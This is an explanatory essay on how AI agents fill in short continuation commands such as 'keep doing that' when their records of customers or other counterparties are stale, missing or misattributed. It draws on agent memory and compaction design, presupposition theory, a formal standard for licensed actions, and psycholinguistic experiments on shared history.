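# How AI agents interpret "continue" and "keep doing that" when their record of the people involved is outdated or missing

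## What a command like "continue" leaves for the agent to fill in

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account or a file system, to carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The user often steers a running task with short continuation commands, such as "continue", "keep doing that" or "do the same for the others". These commands state little of the instruction, so the agent has to recover the rest from earlier events. When the task involves other people or firms (counterparties), those events include a separate relational history with each one, which consists of the messages, agreements and permissions that have passed between the two sides, and the current status. That history can change while the agent is idle, and the agent's record of it may be outdated, incomplete or confused with someone else's.

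Suppose an agent chases unpaid invoices for a small business. It has sent weekly payment reminders to three customers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the user writes "Keep doing that". Alder paid yesterday, but the agent's record still lists the invoice as overdue. Birch agreed to a payment plan by phone, but nobody recorded it. Cedar still owes the full amount.

The obvious reading of the command is that the agent should send this week's reminder to the same three customers. That is right for Cedar, but Alder would get a demand for money it has already paid, and Birch would get a demand that contradicts the plan. The results differ because the facts about the customers differ, even though the agent reads the command the same way each time.

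Reading the command more carefully doesn't help much. The agent could take "that" to mean a rule, "remind whoever is overdue", rather than a fixed list of names, and Alder should then no longer get a reminder. But the agent applies the rule to its own record, where Alder is still overdue, so it sends the same email. Birch's case is harder because the invoice really is unpaid, but its due date has changed.

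Alder's entry is a stale record, a stored statement that was true when the agent wrote it and no longer is. Birch's plan is a missing record, an event that matters to the task but that nobody stored, or that the agent stored and later dropped. A misattributed record is a stored statement attached to the wrong person or source. For example, suppose the user waived Cedar's late fee in the second week and the agent filed the waiver under Alder. Neither file looks wrong on its own. Cedar should still get a reminder, but it will now include the waived fee. Alder's file holds a waiver that nobody granted, which may cost the business money the next time Alder pays late.

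### What the agent has to recover

"Keep doing that" takes for granted that something is under way, which linguists call a presupposition. It leaves the following unstated:

- the activity: sending reminders, and not, say, compiling the list of debtors, which the agent may have done more recently;
- the counterparties it covers: these three customers, or anyone with an overdue invoice, including a fourth customer whose invoice fell due this morning;
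- the point reached: how many reminders each customer has had, and when the last one went out;
- the stopping condition: payment, an agreed plan, a dispute, a date or the user's word;
- the permission: what the user allowed the agent to do in the user's name, within what limits, and whether that still stands.

Alder has met the stopping condition. Birch arguably has too, in a way the user may not have had in mind when the task began.

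Software with a literal "continue" function needs rules for some of these items. Claude Code, a coding agent, saves each conversation as a session that the user can reopen with a "continue" option. According to Anthropic, its developer, this restores the conversation or, if the program has shortened it, the latest summary and the messages that the summary does not cover. It also restores scheduled tasks that have not expired and any active goal, though the goal's turn count and timer reset. A tool call that was still running when the program stopped does not run again. If an agent crashed while emailing Birch, that rule would prevent a duplicate, though the reopened conversation might not show whether the first email had been sent.

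Permissions depend on how the user resumes. At a terminal, the "continue" option normally restores the permission mode that was in force when the session ended. In a non-interactive run, such as one launched by a script, the same option normally starts with the permissions of a new run. The restored conversation is not updated, so if it listed Alder as overdue when it closed, it will still do so when it reopens, even if that is no longer true.

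OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, limits what an agent may do to a "scope of autonomy" that agent and user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for approval. The agent should keep side effects, including emails, to a minimum. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a semi-structured form, with fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until it has confirmation of a new scope.

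A scope for the reminders might name the mailbox, the three customers and an end date. The agent would then stop on that date, but it wouldn't stop when Alder paid unless the scope also included "until paid" and the agent could find out about payments.

The *Model Spec* also has a default for messages that might be either a follow-up or a change of subject. The model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant when that is plausible, taking into account how much time has passed. This helps an agent identify which activity "Keep doing that" refers to, but not what the customers have done in the meantime.

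Asking the user to confirm everything would avoid many of these errors, but OpenAI considers confirming every step impractical in many tasks and warns that too many trivial requests could train users to approve them automatically. In its account of its approach to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI expects an agent with an underspecified instruction to fill in details itself while controlling its effects on the world.

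### Where the history sits

The agent errs on Alder because nothing it received recorded the payment. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on extended conversations with language models, represents the model's behaviour at turn $t$ as $\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$: the probability of a response $r_t$, given the conversation so far, $h_t$, and any extra material the system supplies, $z_t$, such as retrieved notes. The underlying state, $s_t$, which includes the user's goals, the progress of the task and relevant outside facts, is a separate variable that does not appear in this formula. Alder's payment changed $s_t$ but not $h_t$ or $z_t$, so the agent is exactly as likely to send the reminder as if Alder had never paid. Whether the agent avoids such errors therefore depends on what information reaches $h_t$ and $z_t$, and how old it is.

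Most immediately, the history sits in the context window, which is all the text a model can draw on while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory. Instructions, messages, tool results and tool definitions all take up room in it. Current Claude models hold up to a million tokens (words or parts of words), which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* compares to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Text in the window does not change when its source does. If the agent read "overdue" in the ledger three weeks ago, that word stays in the window, and a newer entry is added without erasing it.

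When a long task outgrows an agent's context window, the system usually relies on compaction, which replaces the earlier context with something shorter so that the agent can keep working. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model summarizes the older turns and the developer can keep recent turns word for word. The model instance that takes over has to work from this handoff summary. *Compaction*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, also lists methods that involve no summary, including deleting old tool results and trimming the message history.

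OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) compares trimming with summarising in a customer-support setting. Trimming keeps the last few turns intact and removes everything older, including promises and constraints. A summary can preserve much older decisions, but it may omit details or give them the wrong weight, and any false statement in it will affect the agent's later behaviour. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* lists exact file names among the details a summary may lose.

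For the reminders, the danger is a summary line such as "Alder, Birch and Cedar overdue; weekly reminders going out". The line is accurate on the day the agent writes it, but it omits the date on which the agent last checked each account, so an old status looks like a current one. OpenAI's sample prompt for writing summaries partly guards against this with instructions to include timestamps where they exist, use the most recent update when updates conflict, and label uncertain facts "UNVERIFIED", but a status that the agent verified three weeks ago would satisfy all of these rules.

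According to the *Model Spec*, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts part of it, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A user who typed the terms of Cedar's waiver into the conversation last month may therefore write "Keep doing that", assuming the model can still see the terms.

A memory store holds records outside the context window for the agent to retrieve when needed. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every Claude Code session begins with a fresh window, so knowledge from earlier sessions has to come in through written notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that gives the model a directory of files to read, create and edit. One sample entry records that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers follow-ups by email, which is a small piece of relational history. The tool's standard instructions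 warn the model that its context might reset at any moment and that it may lose any progress it has not recorded. Records can go missing in this way, but Birch's plan was missing because the agent never had it.

Notes also go out of date. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming*, its announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, that the older system's saved memories "go stale over time". The new system revises memories in the background, so a note about going to Singapore in July becomes a note about having gone once the trip is over. The date is enough to justify that edit, but an agent can't tell from the date that Alder has paid. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, define selective forgetting as the ability to revise, overwrite or remove stored information when faced with contradictory evidence. An agent could be very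 good at this and still email Alder, because it has received no contradictory evidence.

The way an agent's records are divided affects how likely it is to misattribute them. In Claude Code, if a user resumes one session in two terminals without copying it, the messages from both interleave in a single transcript. Claude Code also ignores a custom name for its storage folder unless the user sets up a separate configuration directory, because the name would otherwise merge the transcripts and notes of every project. An agent that keeps all its reminder notes in one file could similarly mix up its customers. A separate file for each customer lowers this risk, but the agent still has to write to the right one.

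The agent can also check outside systems, such as the ledger, the mailbox and the bank account, with a lookup, a read-only call that checks the current state of something before the agent acts. These systems lag too. The ledger shows Alder's payment only once somebody has posted it, and the mailbox contains what customers wrote but not what they agreed by telephone. If the ledger is up to date, a lookup would keep the agent from sending Alder a reminder. For Birch, the same lookup would return "unpaid", which is true and would seem to confirm that a reminder should go out. Only someone who knew about the call could correct the agent, and the user may not know about it if a colleague took it.

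GitHub (2026) sees the main difficulty in agent memory as keeping stored knowledge valid as the code changes, more than retrieving it. Its coding assistant, Copilot, therefore stores each fact about a codebase with citations to the lines of code that support it. Before relying on a fact, the agent reads those lines, and if they contradict the fact, its instructions encourage it to store a corrected version. The same design would suit Cedar's waiver, because with a pointer to the user's original message, the agent could open the message and see that it names Cedar, not Alder. The design would not help with Birch, because there is no entry to attach a citation to.

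Statements about people are harder to check than statements about code. Copilot also stores users' preferences, with citations that may include the user's own words, but according to GitHub's documentation, it uses its "best judgment" to confirm that a preference still applies. A quotation can prove that the user once asked for weekly reminders to Birch, but not that the user still wants them. GitHub limits this problem by deleting any entry that goes unused for 28 days. If the same rule applied to customer records, a waiver from January could be deleted before the next quarterly invoice falls due in April, leaving the agent with no record instead of a possibly outdated one.

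### Three failures behind one email

A wrong reminder to Alder can come about in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

The agent may misread the command even when its records are accurate. Suppose Alder's account has been clear for months and the reminders were meant only for Birch and Cedar. If the agent takes "that" to cover every customer in the ledger, it will send Alder a reminder too. Naming the recipients in the command would have prevented this.

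The agent may also read the words correctly but apply them to a bad record, as in the original case. Fuller wording wouldn't help, because if the user had written "Send this week's reminder to every customer with an overdue invoice", the agent would still have emailed Alder. The fix has to come from a lookup, better record-keeping or someone who knows the facts.

The agent may also have the right record and not use it. The bookkeeper's note of Alder's payment might be several hundred messages back in the context window, or in a memory file that the agent never opened. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect it calls "context rot", so the agent may not use a fact even when it is in the window. A user can test for this by pointing the agent to the note and repeating the command. If the agent then leaves out the reminder to Alder, it had failed to find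 or use the note.

Alder receives the same email in each of these cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the command, the facts at the time, the contents of the memory store, and the text in the context window when the agent acted. After compaction, the investigator may be unable to read that text. The compacted item that OpenAI's API returns to developers is encrypted and not intended for human readers, so neither the user nor the developer can check whether it still contains the note about Alder's payment.

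## What linguistic theory says such commands take for granted

An investigator must know what a command means before judging whether an agent has misread it. Linguists and philosophers have long studied words like "continue", "again" and "do that" because the meaning of these words depends heavily on what came earlier.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists "stop" and "continue" among the words that trigger a presupposition. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" asserts that China no longer stockpiles them and presupposes that it used to. The usual test for a presupposition is whether it survives, or "projects", when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" leaves open whether China stockpiles them now but still conveys that it used to.

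"Keep reminding Birch" behaves the same way. "Don't keep reminding Birch" and "Should I keep reminding Birch?" both convey that reminders have been going out. If the agent asks that question when no reminder has ever reached Birch, and the user answers "No", the answer rules out future reminders but does not correct the false claim about past ones.

"Keep" presupposes only that the activity was under way, not that it was working, that anyone had authorised it, or that the reason for it still holds. A user who writes "keep reminding Birch" probably assumes that Birch is late with a payment, but that assumption comes from the purpose of a reminder, not from "keep".

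Linguists disagree about whether the presupposition is part of the verb's meaning. Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, argue that change-of-state verbs such as "stop" have no built-in presupposition, and that hearers infer the earlier state from what the verb describes. On either account, the hearer has to identify the earlier activity to understand the command.

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in a 1990 manuscript, "Presupposition and Anaphora", that "again" refers back to a particular earlier event. Sæbø, in *Anaphoric Presuppositions and Zero Anaphora*, reports one of Kripke's examples. Someone says that there will be pizza on John's birthday, so there shouldn't be pizza again on Mary's. Listeners conclude at once that John's birthday comes first. If "again" required only that people had eaten pizza at some earlier time, which everyone already knows, listeners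 would have no reason to conclude anything about the order of the birthdays. Instead, they look for a specific earlier occasion, find John's birthday, and infer that it comes before Mary's.

Such adjustments can go wrong. Another of Sæbø's examples gives the month in which a man named Jack broke a leg, then adds that a second man "also" broke one when he was 15. Readers infer that Jack was 15 when he broke his, though nobody has said so. They attach the presupposition to an event they already know about and add the missing details to it, rather than imagine another event.

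This habit is awkward for an agent with a missing record to copy. Suppose the user writes next quarter, "Give Birch extra time again", meaning the payment plan that Birch agreed to by phone. The agent's file doesn't mention the plan, but it does contain an email from the spring in which the business gave Birch ten more days. That email plausibly fits "again", so the agent offers ten days. If the file had been empty, the agent would have found nothing that "again" could refer to, and so would have had a reason to ask.

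"Too" also needs a specific antecedent. Abrusán, in *On the focus-sensitive presupposition triggers too, again, also, even*, describes both words as sensitive to focus, which speakers often mark by stress. "Email Birch too" can mean that Birch, as well as Alder, should get an email, or that Birch should get an email as well as a phone call. A speaker would normally show which is meant by stressing "Birch" or "email", but a typed command has no stress.

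### Where "do that" and "do the same" get their content

"Keep doing that" contains a second gap, the word "that". Linguists call an expression anaphoric if it takes its content from the context. *Deep and Surface Anaphora* (Hankamer and Sag, 1976) distinguishes two ways this happens, using scenes in which nobody has yet spoken. In one, Hankamer tries to stuff a nine-inch ball through a six-inch hoop. Sag can say "It's not clear that you'll be able to do it", but "It's not clear that you'll be able to" sounds odd unless Hankamer has first said what he plans to do.

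Hankamer and Sag call "do it" a deep anaphor, which can take its meaning from the situation. The bare "able to" is a surface anaphor, which needs earlier words in a suitable grammatical form. After "The oats had to be taken down to the bin", one can say "so Bill did it" but not "so Bill did", because the earlier sentence has no active verb phrase that "did" could replace.

"Do that" behaves like "do it", so a user can say it about something that is happening but that nobody has mentioned. "Please do" looks like a surface anaphor and usually follows a question such as "Shall I send Birch a reminder?" But Hankamer and Sag note in a footnote that commands are exceptions to their rule. A person facing a raised cleaver can shout "please don't!" although nobody has said a word. They had no explanation for this. Critics found other exceptions, and the linguist Paul Schachter published direct counterevidence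 in 1977. Hankamer replied that Schachter's examples were a set of special cases, and a later essay, *Hankamer Was!*, defends that reply.

Unlike "keep doing that", bare "continue" has no word that stands for the activity. Hankamer and Sag discuss verbs with the same gap, including "refuse", "volunteer" and "approve", and show that the situation can fill it. A mother who sees the father feeding the baby a chocolate bar for dinner can say "I don't approve" without naming what she disapproves of. "Continue" is not among their examples, but it seems to work the same way.

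Sæbø offers a reason why readers fill the gap as they do. In "John is finally stepping down as manager despite efforts to dissuade him", readers understand that people tried to dissuade John from stepping down. "Dissuade" presupposes that John planned to do something, and whatever satisfies that presupposition also fills the gap. On this account, "continue" presupposes that some activity $P$ was under way, and the command is to do $P$. The agent therefore has to identify only one activity, and if it is wrong about what was under way, it is also wrong about what the user ordered.

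That search is harder for an agent than for a person in the room, because the agent and the user rarely see the same situation. When the user types "do that for the others", they may be looking at Cedar's reply in the inbox, while the latest item in the agent's context window is an export from the ledger.

"Do the same for Birch" raises a further problem. Suppose the user writes "I sent Alder its invoice. Do the same for Birch." The word "its" can be carried over in two ways, which linguists call the strict and the sloppy reading:

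$$\text{strict: } \lambda x.\ \text{send}(x, \text{invoice}(\text{Alder})) \qquad \text{sloppy: } \lambda x.\ \text{send}(x, \text{invoice}(x))$$

Here $\lambda x$ marks the slot into which the hearer puts a new recipient. If the recipient is Birch, the strict reading means sending Birch Alder's invoice, and the sloppy reading means sending Birch its own. If the recipient is Alder, both readings give the same result, so what the user did for Alder cannot show which one was meant. Kehler and Shieber, in *Anaphoric Dependencies in Ellipsis*, discuss how grammar makes several such readings available and treat the choice among them as a pragmatic matter that depends on what the speaker intended.

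Common sense rules out the strict reading here, since Birch has no use for Alder's invoice and should not see it. Common sense is less helpful with "I gave Alder until the 30th. Do the same for Birch." The user may want the same date for both customers, or the same number of extra days counted from each customer's due date.

The agent's records may make this worse. Many theories of ellipsis assume that some representation of the first sentence marks what each pronoun depends on. A log of the agent's actions might contain only a file name and Alder's email address, without showing whether the agent chose that file because it was the recipient's invoice or because the user wanted that particular file sent. Even if the agent correctly picks the sloppy reading, it still needs Birch's history, including the invoice, due date and agreements, which it can't learn from Alder's case.

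### Common ground and accommodation

Speakers leave so much out because they rely on what they share with their hearers. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, gives a definition of this shared background. Write $A\varphi$ for "every party accepts $\varphi$ for the purpose of the conversation" and $B\psi$ for "every party believes $\psi$". Then

$$\varphi \text{ is common ground} \iff A\varphi \wedge BA\varphi \wedge BBA\varphi \wedge \dots$$

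A claim $\varphi$ is common ground when all parties accept it, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that, and so on. Accepting a claim means treating it as true for some reason, such as belief, politeness or convenience. A speaker presupposes whatever they believe to be common ground. Stalnaker was writing about people, and how far the belief conditions fit a language model is an open question. Acceptance is easier to apply to a model, since an agent that sends Birch a demand is treating Birch's payment as overdue.

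Common ground belongs to a particular group, so a nickname that one conversation partner understands may puzzle another. The payment plan is common ground between Birch and the colleague who took Birch's call, but not between the agent and either of them.

Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things, and points out that nobody may notice. Whether the context is defective in Birch's case depends on who took the call. If the user took it and supposes that the agent knows about it, the context is defective, because the user presupposes the plan and the agent presupposes the original due date. Each has reason to think they agree. If the colleague took the call and told nobody, the user and the agent presuppose the same thing. Their context is then not defective by Stalnaker's definition, and the agent understands the command exactly as the user meant it, but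 Birch still gets the wrong email.

Hearers often repair a gap in the common ground without comment. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this accommodation. If someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into place at that moment, within limits and provided nobody objects. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't change the count to four. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know Alice had a sister, but he accepts it and the conversation moves on, because Alice is in a position to know.

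"Keep reminding Birch" can be treated the same way. An agent that finds no earlier reminders on file could reasonably conclude that someone else had been sending them. The user usually knows what they have been doing themselves, but may know no more than the agent about whether Birch has agreed new terms with a colleague.

Lewis extends accommodation to permission. When one person controls what another may do, the first person's statement about what is permissible can become true because they made it. If the user writes "You can keep offering customers an extra week" and the agent had no such permission before, it arguably has it now. Lewis also notes a gap in the rule, since a statement that *some* actions of a certain type are permissible does not settle which ones.

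The user's words can create a permission, because it is the user's to give, but they cannot make Birch's payment overdue. When an agent accommodates a factual presupposition, it changes only what the conversation takes for granted. The condition that nobody objects offers little protection here, since the people who could object are Birch and the colleague, and Birch will see the message only after the agent has sent it.

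Accommodation fails when the hearer can't tell what to add. In one of Stalnaker's cases, Alice gestures vaguely towards several women and says "she is the senior senator from California". Bob can see that Alice thinks it's obvious which woman she means, but he doesn't know which one it is, so he can't go along with the presupposition even if he wants to. "Tonight Sam is having dinner in New York too", said out of the blue, fails for a similar reason. Everyone knows that other people are having dinner in New York, but the hearer needs to know whom the speaker has in mind.

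The linguist Irene Heim, whom Sæbø quotes, draws the same contrast between "Bill was at the party too" and "My car broke down". The hearer of the remark about the car knows exactly what to add, namely that the speaker has a car. Sæbø doubts that this is the whole explanation, because "The woman's been fired" is hard to accommodate even though the hearer knows to add that there is a woman. A link to something already familiar seems to help, as "my car" is linked to the speaker.

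By this reasoning, "Keep reminding Birch" is easy to accommodate because it names both the activity and the customer. "Make Birch the same offer again" is harder to accommodate if the file contains no offer or several. If there are several, the hearer might choose the most prominent one. Lewis describes how "the cat" refers to whichever cat is most salient at that point in the conversation, so a speaker discussing two cats can shift the reference from one to the other and back. An agent could likewise take "the same offer" to mean the one it saw last. But Lewis warns that relying too heavily on such shifts, which leave the listener confused even when the speaker gets away with them, is poor conversational practice.

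### Why users are brief

Much of this work builds on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in lectures in 1967 that people interpret one another on the assumption that they are cooperating. Grice described this assumption through several maxims, two of which explain short commands. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Under the maxim of manner, they should be clear, which includes being brief and avoiding ambiguity. A user who believes that the agent remembers the reminders therefore has good reason to write "Keep doing that" instead of repeating the names, dates and conditions.

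According to Stalnaker, cooperative speakers assume that the information needed to interpret their words is available to the hearer. Under Grice's maxims, what a speaker should say depends on what the speaker believes the hearer knows. If that belief is wrong, the speaker can follow every maxim and still mislead.

A user's omissions can also mislead, because hearers draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The knave stole most of the tarts," which suggests that he did not steal all of them, because a speaker who knew he had would have said so. Similarly, "Keep doing that" with no exceptions suggests that there are none. If Birch were now on a plan, a cooperative user who knew it would surely mention it.

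But that inference holds only if the user thinks the agent needs telling. A user who believes the plan is already on file would leave it out as redundant. So a command that doesn't mention Birch could be worded the same way whether there is no plan, the user considers the plan too well known to repeat, or the user has never heard of it.

Such conclusions, which Grice called implicatures, are easy to withdraw. A speaker can say, "The knave stole most of the tarts, in fact all of them." Similarly, the user can add "though not Birch, of course" without contradiction. The "of course" would show that the user took the exception to be common knowledge.

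### A standard for when an agent may act

None of this yet gives a rule for when an agent should go ahead. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, derive one from presupposition theory. Their running example is a request to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". It takes for granted that one reservation fits the description, and the agent's search may show that there are two. In set notation, their definition of a licensed action comes to this:

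$$a \text{ is licensed} \iff \Pi(u) \subseteq \{\varphi : \sigma \subseteq \varphi\} \cup (Q_a \cap V_a) \cup D_a$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $u$ is the user's instruction, and $a$ is the action by which the agent would carry it out.
- $\Pi(u)$ is the set of claims on which the action relies, whether the user presupposes them or states them.
- $\varphi$ is one such claim. Formally it is a subset of $S$, the set of all possible states of the environment, and it contains the states in which the claim is true.
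- $\sigma$, also a subset of $S$, is the agent's evidence: the states that could have produced everything the agent has observed.
- $Q_a$ is the set of claims that the agent has put to the user as open.
- $V_a$ is the set of claims that the user, before the action, has decided in its favour, or despite which the user has explicitly authorised the action as it stands.
- $D_a$ is the set of claims about which the agent has told the user while the action can still be undone.

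Every claim behind an action must be settled by evidence, resolved by the user, or disclosed while the action can still be reversed. A claim $\varphi$ is settled when it is true in every state the evidence allows ($\sigma \subseteq \varphi$), refuted when it is true in none of them ($\sigma \cap \varphi = \emptyset$), and open otherwise. An agent that acts without meeting this standard "over-reaches". Zhao and colleagues find a precedent in American agency law, under which an agent who should notice that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

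Alder may have paid since the "overdue" entry was made three weeks ago, so $\sigma$ contains some states in which Alder owes money and others in which it does not. The claim that Alder owes money is open until a lookup in an up-to-date ledger refutes it.

For Birch, the reminder assumes at least that the invoice is unpaid and that no later agreement has changed the due date. The agent can check payment in the ledger, but the phone call left no record it can find, so $\sigma$ still contains states with a plan and states without one. The agent also can't take back a sent email, so it has to ask rather than rely on disclosure, unless the system holds outgoing messages for a few hours and shows them to the user.

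But any customer might have phoned, so the same argument, applied strictly, would require the agent to ask about Cedar too, and to ask again next week. Zhao and colleagues accept this kind of consequence. Their standard requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a problem is, while many other proposals weigh the value of a question against the burden of asking it. OpenAI's worry about users who approve everything automatically is relevant to such frequent questions.

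Much therefore depends on which claims go into $\Pi(u)$, and the definition sets no limit. "Keep doing that" presupposes, in the linguist's sense, only that reminders were going out. The claim that Birch has no new due date is inferred from the purpose of the reminders. If $\Pi(u)$ includes every claim of that kind, the agent will rarely be free to act. If it includes only what the words presuppose, the standard permits the email to Birch.

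### When looking cannot help

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can achieve before it asks. A world $w$ is one possible setting for the agent's work, made up of its user, its tools, the stored records and whatever standing instructions the operator has given. A policy $\pi$ covers the model, its prompt and any checks. It maps the transcript so far to the next move, which is a read-only call, a question or the action. In world $w$, an agent with policy $\pi$ has probability $\alpha_w(\pi)$ of taking the action before asking any question.

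Two worlds $w$ and $w'$ with the same instruction and standing instructions are observationally equivalent if, whatever the transcript so far, every read the agent may make returns results with the same distribution in both. In that case, for every policy,

$$\alpha_w(\pi) = \alpha_{w'}(\pi).$$

The proof is by induction on the number of moves. At the start, the agent has the same text in both worlds. Suppose the transcripts have the same distribution after $n$ moves. The policy picks the next move from the transcript alone, so that move has the same distribution in both worlds, and if it is a read, so does the result. The transcripts therefore have the same distribution after $n+1$ moves. The transcript shows whether the agent acted before asking, so the probability that it did is the same in both worlds.

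There is also a version for worlds that differ slightly:

$$|\alpha_w(\pi) - \alpha_{w'}(\pi)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_w^\pi, P_{w'}^\pi).$$

Here $P_w^\pi$ is the distribution of transcripts up to the first move that is not a read. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of transcripts.

Let $w$ be the world in which Birch never called and $w'$ the world in which Birch agreed a plan by phone and nobody recorded it. The ledger, the mailbox and the agent's notes are the same in both, so if the agent sends the reminder without asking in 90% of runs in $w$, it also does so in 90% of runs in $w'$. If one phone agreement in twenty leaves a trace in a calendar that the agent may read, the distance between what the agent sees in the two worlds is at most 0.05, and the agent still sends the reminder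 without asking in at least 85% of runs with a plan.

The same paper also shows that if the two worlds are observationally equivalent, an added check, such as a line in the prompt telling the agent to be careful, lowers the rate of acting by the same amount in both. A warning that cuts the wrong reminders from 90% to 40% also cuts the right ones to 40%. The agent can tell the two worlds apart only if the business gives it something new to read, such as a shared call log, or if it asks someone.

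Asking helps if the user took the call, because the user's answer then differs between the two worlds. If only the colleague knows, the user says "Yes, go ahead" in both. The same induction then still applies after the question, and the agent sends the reminder equally often in both worlds. That reminder is licensed under the definition, because the agent raised the claim and the user decided it. The agent can still send Birch the wrong email, since the standard only determines whether it was entitled to act.

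Theory also can't show how often agents fail. The equality between the two worlds holds whether an agent always, sometimes or never sends the reminder. The linguistic evidence doesn't show failure rates either, since it consists largely of judgements about which sentences people find natural, and Hankamer and Sag themselves call some of these judgements delicate. Measuring the rates requires running agents. Zhao and colleagues also ran agents, but they tested only whether one record fits a description and whether a record is empty, not claims about who has authority to do what.

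## Experiments on how people keep track of shared history with each partner

People also give each other short instructions that depend on a shared past, and psychologists have measured how well these work. In the usual experiment, one person repeatedly tells another which of several objects to pick. The researchers may then change the partner or what the partner can see.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs ran the best-known version in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986). Two students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of 12 cards, each showing a tangram, an abstract figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange their cards the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs each did this six times, with a new order each time.

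Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

Some of this might have come from elimination, since the last figure left on the table hardly needs describing. On the first trial, directors used 4.6 fewer words for each successive position in the array. By the sixth trial the drop was only 0.4 words per position, although elimination was just as useful as before. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that the pairs had come to rely on descriptions both partners had already accepted.

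Matchers usually accepted a description by saying "okay" or by letting the director move on. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that moving on shows only that the listener believes they have understood. An agent that carries out "Keep doing that" without comment gives the user the same signal, even if the two have different reminders in mind. Some feedback still seems necessary, since speakers in earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer shortened their phrases only if the listener could talk back.

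### Agreements on wording

In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark gave the name "conceptual pacts" to temporary agreements between two people to view an object in a particular way. Speakers in their experiments first had to pick out one shoe among several, so they called it something like "the loafer". When the other shoes were gone, "the shoe" would have been enough, but many speakers kept saying "loafer". They did this more with the partner who had learned the term than with a new one.

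Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested what happens when a speaker departs from a conceptual pact, an agreement between partners on what to call something. A speaker working with the experimenters repeatedly called an object, say, "the shiny cylinder". Then either that speaker or a newcomer referred to it again, using the same phrase or a different one, "the silver pipe". Listeners were slower to look at the object when the original speaker switched to the new phrase than when a newcomer used it. They seem to have expected a familiar partner to keep to the agreed term unless the partner meant something else, so they must have retained some memory of who had used it.

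Listeners understood the old phrase equally quickly whether their original partner or a newcomer said it, even though they had never agreed on it with the newcomer. This does no harm when a phrase means the same thing to everyone. But "the usual extension" might mean ten days for Birch and thirty for Alder, and an agent that understands it equally fast from both may not stop to check which is meant.

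### Forgetting what the other person can't see

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, found that people often fail to allow for what a partner can see. Participants sat in front of a rack of 16 slots, some of them closed off on the side facing the director, who gave the instructions. In one display the participant could see three candles, but the smallest was hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", the right choice was the smaller of the two they could both see.

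When the object hidden from the director fit the description, participants reached for it in 23% of trials. They corrected themselves in about a quarter of those cases and otherwise moved the wrong object. When the hidden object didn't fit the description, nobody reached for it. In a second experiment, participants had hidden the objects themselves, so they almost certainly knew what the director couldn't see, but they still reached for the wrong object in 20% of trials. Even when they chose correctly, the hidden object slowed them by about 0.7 seconds at the median.

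An agent can make the same error. Suppose the user asks it to "resend the latest invoice to Cedar", meaning the one from March, but a colleague issued another this morning. The agent has just read the new invoice in the ledger and may send that one, because it is literally the latest.

Researchers on both sides accept that people use what they know about a partner and that they make mistakes, so these results contradict the work on pacts less than they seem to. The two sides disagree about when people use that knowledge. On the older view, which Clark helped to develop, listeners search only among things they share with the speaker. Keysar and colleagues argue that listeners also consider whatever fits from their own point of view, and use shared knowledge to correct the result. But they concede that they can't tell from their data whether shared knowledge has no influence at first or only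 a weak one. In fact, their participants were already looking more at the shared objects in the five seconds before the critical instruction.

Later eye-tracking studies found effects of shared knowledge from the earliest moments. *Partner-specific adaptation in dialog*, a review, reanalyses Metzing and Brennan's experiment and concludes that partner effects can appear early. Much of the dispute is therefore about the first second or so of understanding, which matters little for an agent that can check its records before it sends anything. The rate of wrong final choices is more relevant, but the 20% figure doesn't carry over to ordinary conversation, because Keysar and colleagues put a tempting wrong answer into every test display.

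In those displays, the speaker only lacked some information. *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025) studied speakers whose information was out of date. The speaker looked at four symbols on a screen, prepared a description of one, such as "large A", and turned away. One symbol then changed while only the listener was watching, and the speaker gave the description without looking back.

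The 32 listeners in the first experiment chose correctly on 99.6% of the main trials. On some other trials, the change meant that the description might fit two symbols or name one that was no longer there. Listeners still chose correctly on 96.6% of these trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They responded more slowly when the old and new displays conflicted. A listener who hears "large" can often pick the target before hearing the noun if only one pair of objects differs in size, but these listeners did so only when both displays allowed it. A second experiment, in which the speaker's view was out of date on every trial, gave the same pattern.

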